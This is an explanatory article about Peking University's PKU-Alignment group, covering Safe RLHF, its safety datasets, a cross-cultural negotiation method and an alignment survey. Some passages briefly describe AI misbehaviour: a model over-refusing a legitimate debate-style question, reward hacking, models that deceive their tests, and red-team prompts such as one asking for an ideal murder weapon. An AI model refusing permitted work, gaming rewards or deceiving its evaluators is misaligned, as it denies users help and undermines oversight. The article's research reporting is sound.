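# PKU-Alignment: Yaodong Yang's AI alignment group at Peking University

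## The group and its place in Chinese AI safety

PKU-Alignment is a research group at Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yaodong Yang, an assistant professor there, leads it. The group studies AI alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend and in keeping with human values. Its best-known work is Safe RLHF, a way to train language models to be helpful within a safety limit. Its members have also released open datasets and software, a long survey of alignment research, and a paper arguing that language models resist alignment. That paper won a best paper award in 2025 at ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics.

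The PKU-Alignment Group describes itself on its home page as a "research interest group" within the larger PAIR Lab. *Yaodong YANG* (2023), a profile from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), gives the lab's full name as the PKU Alignment and Interaction Lab. Students do much of the writing. Jiaming Ji, one of Yang's doctoral students, appears on most of the alignment papers, and Josef Dai (who also publishes as Juntao Dai), Boyuan Chen and Tianyi Qiu also appear repeatedly.

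### From games and robots to language models

Yang worked in other fields before turning to alignment. He earned a doctorate at University College London, worked for the insurer AIG and for Huawei in Britain, and taught at King's College London before moving to Beijing. An early staff page, Peking University's *Yaodong Yang*, lists his fields as game theory, multi-agent systems and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The page does not mention language models. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Yaodong Yang*, a profile from his 2024–2025 fellowship, his team won a contest in 2022 for controlling a simulated hand.

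The group turned to language models in 2023 but for a while also continued its work on robotics and reinforcement learning. Ji's home page, *Jiaming Ji*, lists dated news from those months. In November and December 2023, journals accepted papers on two-handed robot manipulation and on reinforcement learning among agents that differ from one another. The alignment survey also came out that November. In January 2024, ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted Safe RLHF and a paper on safe reinforcement learning. In February, the group released Aligner, a small model that corrects another model's answers.

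The move from reinforcement learning to language model alignment was smaller than it looks, because the usual way of aligning a language model is a form of reinforcement learning. Researchers who train robots had also long worked on how to earn a reward without breaking something.

### How a model learns from preferences

A language model gets most of its abilities in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, where it learns to predict text from a vast corpus. The resulting model can continue almost any text, whether the advice in it is good or bad. Developers then change the model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a kind of fine-tuning based on people's judgements.

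Suppose someone asks a model how to get rid of a wasps' nest in the attic, and the model writes two answers. Answer A explains how to burn the nest with a petrol-soaked rag and a lighter. Answer B recommends waiting until dusk, spraying foam from a distance, and calling a pest controller if the nest is large. A person reads both and marks B as better. The prompt, the two answers and the mark make up one item of preference data.

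Developers collect many thousands of such items and train a reward model on them. This is a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r, for how good the answer is. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, links the numbers to the choices:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A))))

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives each answer a 50% chance of winning. If B leads by one point, its chance is about 73%, and if it leads by three points, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the scores have no natural zero and can show that B ranks above A, but not whether either answer is acceptable.

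In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. Without this penalty, the language model tends to produce strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

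One weakness arises at the first step, when a person comparing two answers has to weigh usefulness and danger in a single choice. Someone else might weigh them differently and pick an answer because it is quick. Safe RLHF addresses this problem by scoring usefulness and danger separately.

### Work on Chinese models, and the institutions

The group has contributed to models that other organisations built. According to the Berggruen Institute, Yang took "the leadership role" in alignment and open-source work for three of them: Baichuan2, which the Beijing start-up Baichuan released in September 2023; Pengcheng Naohai 33B, from a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen; and the HKGAI models, from a publicly funded centre in Hong Kong. This claim comes from a biography that gives no detail on which of the group's methods or data went into which model.

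Ji is also a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology under the computer scientist Yike Guo, and mentions having worked on both Baichuan2 and the Hong Kong model. Guo co-authored several of the group's papers from 2025 and 2026, including *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which describes one of the Safe RLHF datasets.

Yang holds several posts besides the professorship. By the time of the Berggruen fellowship, he was Chief Scientist for LLM (large language model) Safety at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed non-profit laboratory. At Peking University, he is executive director of the Center for AI Safety and Governance. He is also chief scientist of a centre that the university runs in Shanghai's Lin-gang development zone. *LLM Safety Alignment Center*, the university's undated description of that centre, mentions Aligner,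 so it dates from February 2024 or later.

The Shanghai centre promotes itself largely in commercial terms. It offers language models to small and medium-sized firms for data analysis and customer service, and suggests uses in schools, hospitals and banks. It presents alignment as a way to make a company more competitive. The same page puts Yang's project funding at more than 30 million yuan, roughly 4 million dollars, from national and city science bodies and from joint laboratories with companies. That total covers all of his projects, and nothing indicates how much went to safety.

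Peking University also belongs to two bodies with AI safety in their names, but the evidence does not show that Yang's group is the reason. One is the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment ("superalignment" means keeping systems more capable than people under control). The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences leads the laboratory, which it built jointly with Peking University and Beijing Normal University. Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established* introduces that university's own researchers and nobody from Peking University, so it is unclear whether Yang's group takes part.

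Backers of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) present it as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes of other countries. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* lists Peking University, as an institution, among the founding members. This membership does not show who represents the university in the association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call the association's emergence "a pivotal moment" for the governance of advanced AI in China.

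### An outside account

Most public information about the group's standing comes from its own members and their employers. An exception is *The State of AI Safety in China*, a May 2024 report by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows and promotes AI safety work in China. Concordia's staff gathered papers from April 2023 onward that had substantial Chinese authorship and dealt with the safety of advanced models. They found nearly 15 a month over the latest six months, up from 6 a month over the previous seven. The report names 11 key research groups, most of them in universities, including Yang's, which it labels "PKU CAISG / PAIR".

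To be included, a group needed at least one researcher who was among the last two or three authors, the usual place for whoever supervised the work, on at least three papers in the collection. Four groups were new to the list that spring. Yang's was not one of them, so it had also been on the previous list, from October 2023. It was one of eight groups with a senior author who had won or been nominated for a paper award at a top conference, or who appeared in a ranking of highly cited scientists.

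This is decent evidence that the group was productive and that its leader had a track record. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the safety work, since the honours could be for any work, including robotics, and Concordia's staff call these measures "incomplete and lagging". They credit Yang with papers on "sociotechnical alignment" and on having weaker models correct stronger ones. They also found that alignment was the most popular direction in China, with much less work on interpreting what goes on inside large models, and the group's output fits that pattern.

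Peking University lists China's Ministry of Science and Technology among the funders of Yang's projects. Concordia's report *The State of AI Safety in China* quotes an essay by the minister, Yin Hejun, who called AI the "largest variable" in the reordering of national competitiveness and also supported wider international cooperation on governing it. In Concordia's interpretation, Chinese officials do not see capability and safety as a trade-off.

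### Whose values should a model learn?

A model trained on preference data takes on some of the outlook of the people who provided it, and rivalry between countries makes the choice of those people more sensitive. The group's main answer so far uses game theory, the field Yang started in. In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from the finding that language models lean towards the views of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They then try to have models representing different cultures negotiate a common position.

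To build the negotiators, the researchers chose one country from each of eight cultural clusters: Iraq, the United States, Russia, Mexico, China, Denmark, Spain and Thailand. For every question in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, they generated written questions and answers, with the answers in roughly the same proportions as each country's real replies. They then fine-tuned one model per country on the resulting examples, about 150,000 in total. They argue that prompting alone would not be enough because safety-trained models represent many cultures poorly.

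Two such models then negotiate over a disputed topic as follows.

1. Each side starts with a few guidelines, short statements of what its culture holds on the topic and why, and gives them equal weight.
2. A program scores every pairing of guidelines and computes a Nash equilibrium: a set of weights for each side such that neither can do better by changing its own weights alone.
3. Each side looks at the other's current weights and drafts new guidelines. It picks the one that would score best against them, and adds it if the score improves.
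4. The two steps repeat until neither side has anything to add. The final weights are the consensus.

The score has three parts. Consistency measures how close a guideline stays to the culture's opening position, acceptance measures how close it comes to what the other side is currently stressing, and novelty measures how much it differs from the culture's own earlier proposals. Software computes all three from how similar sentences are in meaning, and the researchers weighted them 5:5:2 in the experiments. Without the novelty term, the models tended to repeat themselves.

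Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure on 457 contentious topics, using seven of the 28 possible pairs of countries. They compared it with ordinary debate between the two models and with "consultancy", where each model revises its answer after being told to consider the other culture. They measured the gap in probability between the two models' outputs at the end relative to the start. The negotiation scored 84% on average, and the alternatives scored 39% and 41%. The paper's formula divides the final gap by the initial one, which would make a lower score better, but the researchers treat higher scores as better, so the figure is presumably the share of the gap that closed. They also measured the share of a culture's basic values that survived from its first answer to its last, which was 56% with negotiation and 50% with each alternative.

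The alternatives, consultancy and debate, both failed. Consultancy left the American and Thai models roughly where they had started. Debate produced agreement, but by drawing the Thai model towards the American position. Letting several models argue may therefore not produce neutral answers, since pre-training may pull them all in the same direction.

It is harder to say how much the negotiation's success proves. The procedure optimises for staying near one's opening position while approaching the other side's, which is very similar to what the two measures reward, and the alternatives had no such target. The researchers also claim theoretical guarantees of fairness, but a Nash equilibrium is a condition of stability, and in many games a stable equilibrium favours one side. The evidence for fairness is the observed outcome, which lay near the midpoint between the American and Thai starting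 positions.

A midpoint can also be political. In one example, models for the English-speaking and African-Islamic clusters settled on respect for sovereignty as their leading shared value, with weights of 0.62 and 0.61, and kept human rights in the text as a secondary concern. Governments would disagree about whether that is a fair compromise or a defeat. The researchers concede that such automated negotiation could entrench dominant views if its operators are not open about how it works. They also note that it handles only two parties and that survey data goes out of date.

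The version that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) published at ACL, *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus*, adds large-scale studies with human participants, which partly addresses the worry about the automatic measures. It also further develops the idea of using negotiation records as training data. Fine-tuning several kinds of model on these records reduced the cultural distance between models by up to 95.53%. Reducing this distance is not obviously desirable, because in the 2025 experiments the models that converged also shifted towards the traditional end of the scale between traditional and secular values.

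In *VISA*, much the same team (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has since reported that fine-tuning a model on new knowledge can unintentionally alter its values, even when the training data is mostly factual. They propose a method to protect against this "value drift". So even if developers train a model to hold agreed values, later training may change them.

### A changed setting

When Concordia AI drew up its list in 2024, universities did most of the safety research in China, and its report called companies' internal practices "largely a black box". China's first national standard on the security of generative AI, from February 2024, mentioned deception and self-replication as long-term risks but had no concrete measures against them. By the autumn of 2026, AI safety had become more central to policy. Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in September that the national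 AI regulator had flagged the risk of losing control of AI systems, and that the standards body had issued version 3.0 of its safety governance framework. But in Concordia's own tests of models for early 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

Companies have also begun to act on AI safety. In October 2026 Seed, the AI research arm of TikTok's owner ByteDance, set up a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. The newspaper The Paper described it as the first of its kind at a Chinese frontier laboratory, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). The department is meant to make AI agents safer and to guard against models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its researchers will look for better alignment methods at every stage from pre-training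 to reinforcement learning, and will have models attack and defend against one another automatically, according to *字节Seed新部门，全球招募10位顶尖研究员攻坚AGI安全* (2026) on the news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

Calling the department "first" needs some care, because ByteDance already had a Responsible AI team, which was one of the 11 groups on Concordia's 2024 list, alongside Yang's. The department's staff come from that team and part of the company's Chat team, and its head, Yan Lin, reports to Seed's chief, Wu Yonghui, according to 财经网's *字节跳动Seed单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门* (2026), a notice on the financial site Caijing. The department's rank and resources are new. Seed is hiring ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, and promises them computing capacity comparable to that of the teams building its frontier models, as AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports.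 Seed also plans to work with universities and research institutions but has not named any, and these reports do not connect the department with PKU-Alignment.

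## Safe RLHF and the datasets behind it

Ordinary RLHF trains the reward model on a single preference label that combines helpfulness and harm. A developer who later wants a more cautious model cannot tell from the old labels which choices people made for safety, and so has to collect new ones. PKU-Alignment instead asks annotators about helpfulness and harm separately, and keeps the two judgments apart until the last stage of training.

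### BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF

In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) first did this with answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model that Stanford researchers had made by training Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. Many of the questions came from Anthropic's published collection of red-teaming prompts, which people had written to provoke harmful answers. Ji, Liu and colleagues kept only the opening question of each conversation and had Alpaca write several answers to it, turning up the randomness so that the answers differed.

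More than 70 annotators then worked in two stages. They first checked each question and answer together against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime, and marked the pair as safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. A question about shoplifting can therefore be part of a safe pair if the answer declines and explains the legal risk. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, they had to place every safe answer above every unsafe one.

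"Helpfulness" here means only how well an answer does what the person asked, whatever the request. Ji, Liu and colleagues give the example of someone asking how to make methamphetamine, where a detailed, accurate recipe counts as both helpful and extremely harmful.

The larger release of BeaverTails has 333,963 safety labels and 361,903 comparisons on each of the two scales. The abstract gives the first figure as the number of question-answer pairs, but that figure includes repeated pairs. There are 99,734 distinct pairs, from 16,851 questions, and on average a little over three people labelled each pair. More than half of the labels are "unsafe", and the researchers acknowledge that someone could use the data to train a harmful model.

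*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at ACL in 2025, introduced a successor dataset with 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-answer pairs. Language models wrote 77.6% of the prompts. The researchers wrote examples for each kind of harm, and a model used them to produce new questions in sets of three, from mild to severe. The model then added background stories to make the questions longer and more varied. Three models built on successive generations of Llama wrote the answers. For each prompt, the researchers took one answer, generated ten more, and selected from those least like the first.

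A team of 28 annotators, working with AI, sorted the harms into 19 categories and three levels of severity. People can recover from minor harm without outside help. Moderate harm requires a government agency or professionals, and severe harm requires national or international resources. The dataset also has 166,800 comparisons between answers. Some rank the answers separately on helpfulness and harmlessness, and others record one overall choice, so researchers can compare the two kinds of label.

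Some of the categories contain political judgements. Under "endangering national security", Ji, Hong and colleagues list privately discussing "reactionary topics" as a minor harm and organising regional independence as a severe one. They class an unauthorised medium-sized protest as a moderate harm to public order. BeaverTails has a category for controversial topics and politics, and its creators acknowledge that their annotators' similar cultural backgrounds may have narrowed the range of preferences in the data. A model trained for safety on these labels may learn to avoid some political subjects as well as poisons and bombs.

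Other researchers have used the group's data and models, partly to replace human judges. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), a paper on training for several objectives at once, relabels 10,000 items from BeaverTails with the group's released reward and cost models so that the experiments have a known right answer. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and uses the group's models to simulate human judges. Using models is far cheaper than hiring people, but any blind spot in them carries over into the experiments, where nobody would notice it.

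### How Safe RLHF works

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a training method that uses labels of this kind and two scoring models. The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings in the usual way. The cost model scores harm, with higher scores being worse. Comparisons alone don't give scores a fixed zero point, which a developer needs in order to set a limit.

The safety labels supply that point. In each pair, let w be the more harmful answer and l the less harmful one. Let s be +1 for an answer that annotators called harmful and −1 for one they called harmless. Training the cost model C means minimising the average of

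−log σ(C(w) − C(l)) − log σ(s_w · C(w)) − log σ(s_l · C(l))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The first term is small when the cost model ranks the two answers correctly. The other two push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. If a harmful answer gets a cost of +2, its term adds about 0.13 to the total, and if it gets −2, about 2.13. Dai and colleagues interpret these terms as further comparisons, in which each answer competes with an imaginary one that lies exactly on the line between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero.

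The next step comes from constrained reinforcement learning, which means training that maximises reward while keeping expected cost under a set limit. A robot designer might use it to make a machine walk as fast as possible while keeping the expected number of collisions low. For a language model, the ideal would be to maximise reward while every possible answer to every prompt has a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

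maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ b

Here R is the reward, b is the limit, and E stands for the average over prompts and answers.

A Lagrange multiplier, λ, turns the limit into a penalty on harm. The language model trains to maximise R − λC, while a separate rule adjusts λ. Suppose someone asks how to open another person's padlock. Answer A suggests asking the owner, and has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. Answer B explains how to pick the lock, and has a reward of 3 and a cost of +2. A then scores 1 + 2λ and B scores 3 − 2λ, so training favours B when λ is below 0.5 and A when it is above.

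After each training step k, the multiplier changes as follows:

ln λ_(k+1) = ln λ_k + α · λ_k · (average cost − b)

The learning rate α sets how fast λ changes, and the average cost is a moving average over recent answers. If λ is 1, α is 0.01 and the average cost is 2 above the limit, ln λ rises by 0.02 and λ becomes about 1.02. While the average cost stays above the limit, the penalty for harm keeps rising until safer answers score higher. Once the average cost falls below the limit, λ shrinks and helpfulness counts for more. Updating the logarithm keeps λ above zero but makes a small λ slow to react. At a λ of 0.1, the same excess cost raises ln λ by only a tenth as much.

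### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues ran the whole cycle three times in 2023, starting from Alpaca-7B, and named the resulting models Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round, the current model generated three to six answers per prompt, annotators labelled them, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models before fine-tuning the language model. They set the limit on average cost at 0 in the first round and at −3 in the other two. From the second round, they also attacked the latest model and added the successful attacks to the prompts. One such attack asked Beaver-v1 for the ideal murder weapon, and the response began with a refusal but went on to discuss knives and guns.

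On the evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Human judges and GPT-4 also compared the models' answers in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings. In the human comparisons, Beaver-v3 rated 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. In GPT-4's comparisons, the gains were 245 and 268. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 240 points means winning about 80% of comparisons. These are large improvements, although Alpaca-7B's high rate of harmful answers left a lot of room for them.

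The evidence that separate labels are easier to give is mixed. In the Safe RLHF data, annotators agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they made a single overall choice. But in BeaverTails, which also used two rankings, Ji, Liu and colleagues found agreement of 62.39% on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness, about the same as for the single choice. Dai and colleagues also learned from early talks with the annotation team that workers might struggle to keep the two scales separate, so they wrote guides with examples.

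Models trained on separate labels did better, but by less in the later tests. In the BeaverTails experiments, with GPT-4 as judge, Safe RLHF beat the original Alpaca-7B in 86% of comparisons on helpfulness and 83% on harmlessness. Ordinary RLHF with a single label won 65% and 69%. When Ji, Hong and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models with the newer dataset, Safe RLHF led single-label RLHF by 3 to 6 percentage points on helpfulness and 0.4 to 5.7 points on harmlessness. Both experiments changed the labels and the training algorithm together, so they do not show how much each contributed.

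To test the changing multiplier, Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights on cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The very low and very high weights improved one goal but worsened the other. Even the weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF, again with GPT-4 as judge. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the value at which the multiplier settles should favour much the same answers, so a finer search might have produced results closer to Safe RLHF's. The practical advantage of Safe RLHF is that it makes this search unnecessary. Developers still have to choose the cost limit, which the researchers moved from 0 to −3 after the first round.

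Meta's Llama 2, released before the Safe RLHF paper, already used separate models for different goals. Dai and colleagues cite it, but object that its approach requires people to adjust the weights by hand. Their paper's contribution was to combine the separate scores with an explicit limit and a multiplier that adjusts automatically.

### What the limit allows

A limit on the average cost lets safe answers offset harmful ones. In the padlock example, a model that gives the safe answer half the time and the lock-picking answer the other half has an average cost of zero, which satisfies a limit of zero. Even the stricter limit of −3 would allow one answer with a cost of +6 for every nine at −5, since they average −3.9. The method therefore does not guarantee the fall to 2.45% harmful answers seen in the experiments.

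The limit also depends on the cost model's accuracy. In the first round, the cost model put 95.62% of test answers on the correct side of zero. This fell to about 85% in the second and third rounds, after the researchers had added their own attacks. Some of the errors may reflect disagreement between people, since the annotators of BeaverTails agreed on only 82% of their safety labels.

Dai and colleagues built their own evaluation set because they found none that covered both helpfulness and safety. It combined prompts written for the 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets that they had kept out of training, and a tenth of their own red-teaming prompts. Many of the test questions therefore resembled the training questions. Every conversation had a single turn, so the results do not cover users who build up to a harmful request over several messages.

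Some of the refusals may also have gone too far. When asked to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, Beaver-v2 listed a few, while Beaver-v3 refused because the idea "goes against every principle" of fair education. Dai and colleagues present the first answer as a successful attack and the second as an improvement, but someone could ask the question for a legitimate reason, such as preparing for a debate.

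### Images, robots and proofs

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method in *Safe RLHF-V* to models that take images as well as text. They built a dataset, BeaverTails-V, partly because the images in existing safety datasets often made little difference to whether a model answered harmfully. They report that the method improved safety by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%. These figures are presumably relative to a 50% win rate against the original model, so a 34% gain would mean winning about 67% of comparisons. Across three models and five test sets, with GPT-4o as judge, the win rates ranged from 53% to 85% for safety and from 58% to 87% for helpfulness.

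Training for safety alone often produced safer models than Safe RLHF-V did. On the group's own test set, a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained only for safety won 96% of safety comparisons, against 58% for Safe RLHF-V. This fits the design of Safe RLHF-V, which requires only enough safety to meet a set limit and otherwise trains the model to be helpful.

With images, the multiplier could also make training collapse, so Ji, Chen and colleagues capped it. In the run they describe, the multiplier rose quickly to the cap and stayed there while unsafe answers became rarer. It then fluctuated as the cost hovered near the limit, and finally fell to zero. The cap makes training more stable but weakens the constraint, because the penalty will be too small if meeting the limit requires a higher multiplier than the cap allows.

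The group also brought constrained reinforcement learning back to robotics with SafeVLA (2025), applying it to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements.

The original Safe RLHF paper had no proof of how quickly training would approach the best model within the limit. In April 2026, Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave such proofs for two new algorithms. Both keep the multiplier but drop the reward and cost models, and instead ask people for judgements at every step. For the first algorithm, the average shortfall in helpfulness and the breach of the limit, averaged over training, are both at most of the order of

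1/√T + L · √(log M / M) + γ^H / (1 − γ)

The first term shrinks as the number of training steps, T, grows, and halving it takes four times as many steps. The second shrinks as the number of people who judge each item, M, grows, and L measures how strongly errors in their recorded choices distort the estimated scores. The third shrinks as the length of the sampled interactions, H, grows, and γ, a number below 1, gives later moments less weight.

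These proofs are still a long way from practical use with language models. The first algorithm needs human comparisons for every combination of situation and action at every step. That was feasible in the researchers' test, a simulation with ten situations and four actions, but a language model has far too many combinations. The second algorithm avoids this requirement but converges more slowly. Halving its first error term takes 16 times as many steps.

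Both guarantees also concern averages over training, so a model can break the safety limit along the way, which matters if people inspect or use it before training ends. In November 2026, Chen, Huang and colleagues ran the second algorithm on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, and adjusted only eight added parameters. The model broke the limit at 43.5% of steps. Their alternative drops the multiplier and adds the logarithm of the safety margin to the objective. The logarithm falls steeply as the margin nears zero, which pushes the model away from the limit, and the algorithm also shortens any step that might cross it. In the test, the model never broke the limit and its helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74, compared with 2.94 for the algorithm with the multiplier.

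## The alignment survey, OmniSafe and Align-Anything

Besides its safety datasets, PKU-Alignment has produced three works mainly for other researchers: a survey of the alignment field, a software library for constrained reinforcement learning, and a dataset and training method for models that handle images, sound and video as well as text.

### A survey of the field

*AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) is a survey meant to cover the whole field in a way beginners can follow. The February 2024 version has 24 authors, 16 of them at Peking University. Others were at Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the University of Southern California. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, is also an author, so the assessment of the group in Concordia's 2024 report is less independent than it first appears.

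The survey describes an aligned system by four properties, abbreviated as RICE:

- Robustness means that a system keeps behaving as intended in unfamiliar conditions and under attack. A robust language model refuses to help with a crime even when the user disguises the request with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's training.
- Interpretability means that people can understand the reasoning inside a system. A dishonest model might pass every test of its behaviour, so researchers also want tools that reveal what happens inside the network.
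- Controllability means that people can direct a system, correct it and stop it. A controllable system does not resist when its operators shut it down or change its goal.
- Ethicality means that a system respects the norms and values of human society. It does not treat some groups of people worse than others, for example.

Ji and colleagues treat these properties as intermediate goals that serve alignment, and they don't rank them.

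*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* divides alignment into two phases. The first, forward alignment, is training. Part of it is learning from feedback, as in RLHF. A common failure here is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on an imperfect measure without doing what people wanted. The other part deals with distribution shift, which happens when a system meets situations unlike those in its training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin at the end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct, but the agent had learned the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

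The two failures can be hard to tell apart. When a model trained to be helpful and harmless gives a harmful answer, it has misgeneralised if the annotators would have marked that answer down. But if the annotators gave harmful answers high marks for being helpful, the model is doing what its training rewarded. Safe RLHF's separate labels address the second case but do little about the first.

Backward alignment covers assurance and governance. Assurance means gathering evidence about whether a system is aligned, through safety tests, deliberate attacks and study of the system's internals. Governance means the rules that governments, companies and outside auditors apply. The lessons from both change the requirements for the next round of training, so forward and backward alignment form a cycle. The group's Safe RLHF experiments followed a small version of this cycle, in which attacks on one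 model shaped the training of the next. The word "backward" is slightly misleading, since Ji and colleagues want assurance and governance to happen before and during training as well as afterwards.

Many researchers instead divide alignment into outer alignment, which is whether the goal given to a system matches what its designers want, and inner alignment, which is whether the system's behaviour follows that goal. Ji and colleagues regard these terms as ambiguous and prefer categories that correspond to specific practices at specific stages. Their scheme, unlike the older one, has a natural place for governance. But it sorts the field by what developers and regulators do, so it is less useful for diagnosing why a particular system went wrong.

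### Objections to the four aims

The four aims overlap a good deal. In the survey's table of research areas, every kind of governance has all four as primary objectives, and RLHF has controllability and ethicality. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) gives a reason to expect this overlap. If a system had an internal model of what its actions cause, it could explain why it considers an action risky. The same knowledge would help with controllability, and partly with ethicality, because judging an action requires knowing its effects. The paper also argues for going beyond interpretability to explainability, meaning the system can explain its own reasoning. The survey partly covers this, since its definition of interpretability includes truthful, unconcealed reasoning.

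Overlap between the aims does little harm if RICE is a checklist, but conflict between them is a bigger problem. A model that obeys a terrorist is controllable by the terrorist but isn't ethical. Ji and colleagues conclude that malicious use might not count as a failure of alignment, because the system does what its user intends. They add that such a system is not aligned with universally held values, and that policy will have to deal with the danger. But they don't rank the aims, so RICE gives developers no rule for deciding when a model should refuse an instruction.

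Researchers also disagree about what counts as alignment. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts RICE with a 2022 classification that treats robustness, monitoring and the safety of deployed systems as separate from alignment. On that view, a self-driving car that misreads a dirty road sign is unreliable, and calling it misaligned is confusing. The survey includes robustness because it concerns whether a system keeps the right objective, as well as whether it stays capable. The distinction is sensible, but in practice someone who sees the car fail to stop often can't tell which of the two went wrong.

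In a survey for the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) define value alignment as a continuing process between people and AI agents that has to balance the conflicting ethical and political demands of different groups. RICE lists properties of a system and gives little detail on whose norms define ethicality. Ji and colleagues do discuss how values differ between cultures and how voting theory might combine them, and their cycle allows the requirements to change. McKinlay and colleagues make the conflict part of the definition, which seems closer to the difficulty that the PKU group later met in its work on cross-cultural negotiation.

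### Later versions of the survey

The team announced the survey on the forum LessWrong, in a post also titled *AI Alignment*, and asked readers for missing references. One reader called the survey "a grab bag of things" but praised its explanations of scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people cannot easily judge). The team kept revising the survey, and one later version had 801 references and 58 pages before the bibliography, with new material on weak-to-strong generalisation (using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model) and on the social side of alignment. *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is a shorter account in Chinese with the same four aims and two phases.

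*ACM Computing Surveys* accepted the survey in September 2025 and published a shorter version the next month. The title changed from "A Comprehensive Survey" to "A Contemporary Survey".

### OmniSafe

Researchers in constrained reinforcement learning had little shared software in early 2023. OpenAI had released a package with four algorithms in 2019 but had not maintained it, and it relied on an obsolete version of the machine-learning toolkit TensorFlow. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced a replacement that lists 33 algorithms. Some adjust a Lagrange multiplier, as Safe RLHF does. Others add a fixed kind of penalty, learn from recorded data alone, or plan ahead with a learned model of the environment.

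A user chooses an algorithm and a task, then runs a single file to start training. Several copies of the simulated environment run in parallel and record what the agent does. A component called an adapter converts these records into the form the algorithm needs, and the algorithm updates the agent. To try another formulation of the safety problem, the user replaces only the adapter. One such formulation, Sauté, adds the agent's remaining safety allowance to its observations.

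The test tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, another of the group's projects, which gives the agent a reward and a separate cost at each step. In the velocity tasks, a simulated animal or humanoid earns reward by moving forward and incurs cost by going too fast. In the navigation tasks, a simple robot has to reach a place or press a button while avoiding hazards.

Ji and colleagues set a cost limit of 25 and trained agents for 10 million steps. Their baseline was PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost. On the velocity task with a four-legged "ant", PPO earned an average reward of 5,978 at a cost of 958. PPO-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to PPO, reduced the cost to 12 and the reward to 3,262. This 45% drop in reward is unsurprising, because the task rewards speed and the constraint limits it.

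The navigation results were much worse. On a task where a simulated car has to press the correct button, PPO had a cost of 374. Eight constrained algorithms reduced this to between 32 and 103, but all eight still exceeded the limit of 25. Three of them also stopped doing the task, earning a reward of 1.5 or less, compared with PPO's 17.5. Results also varied widely, with PPO-Lag's cost averaging 56 with a standard deviation of 90. In the full set of results, some algorithms have a cost of exactly 25.00 only because they end an episode once it reaches the limit.

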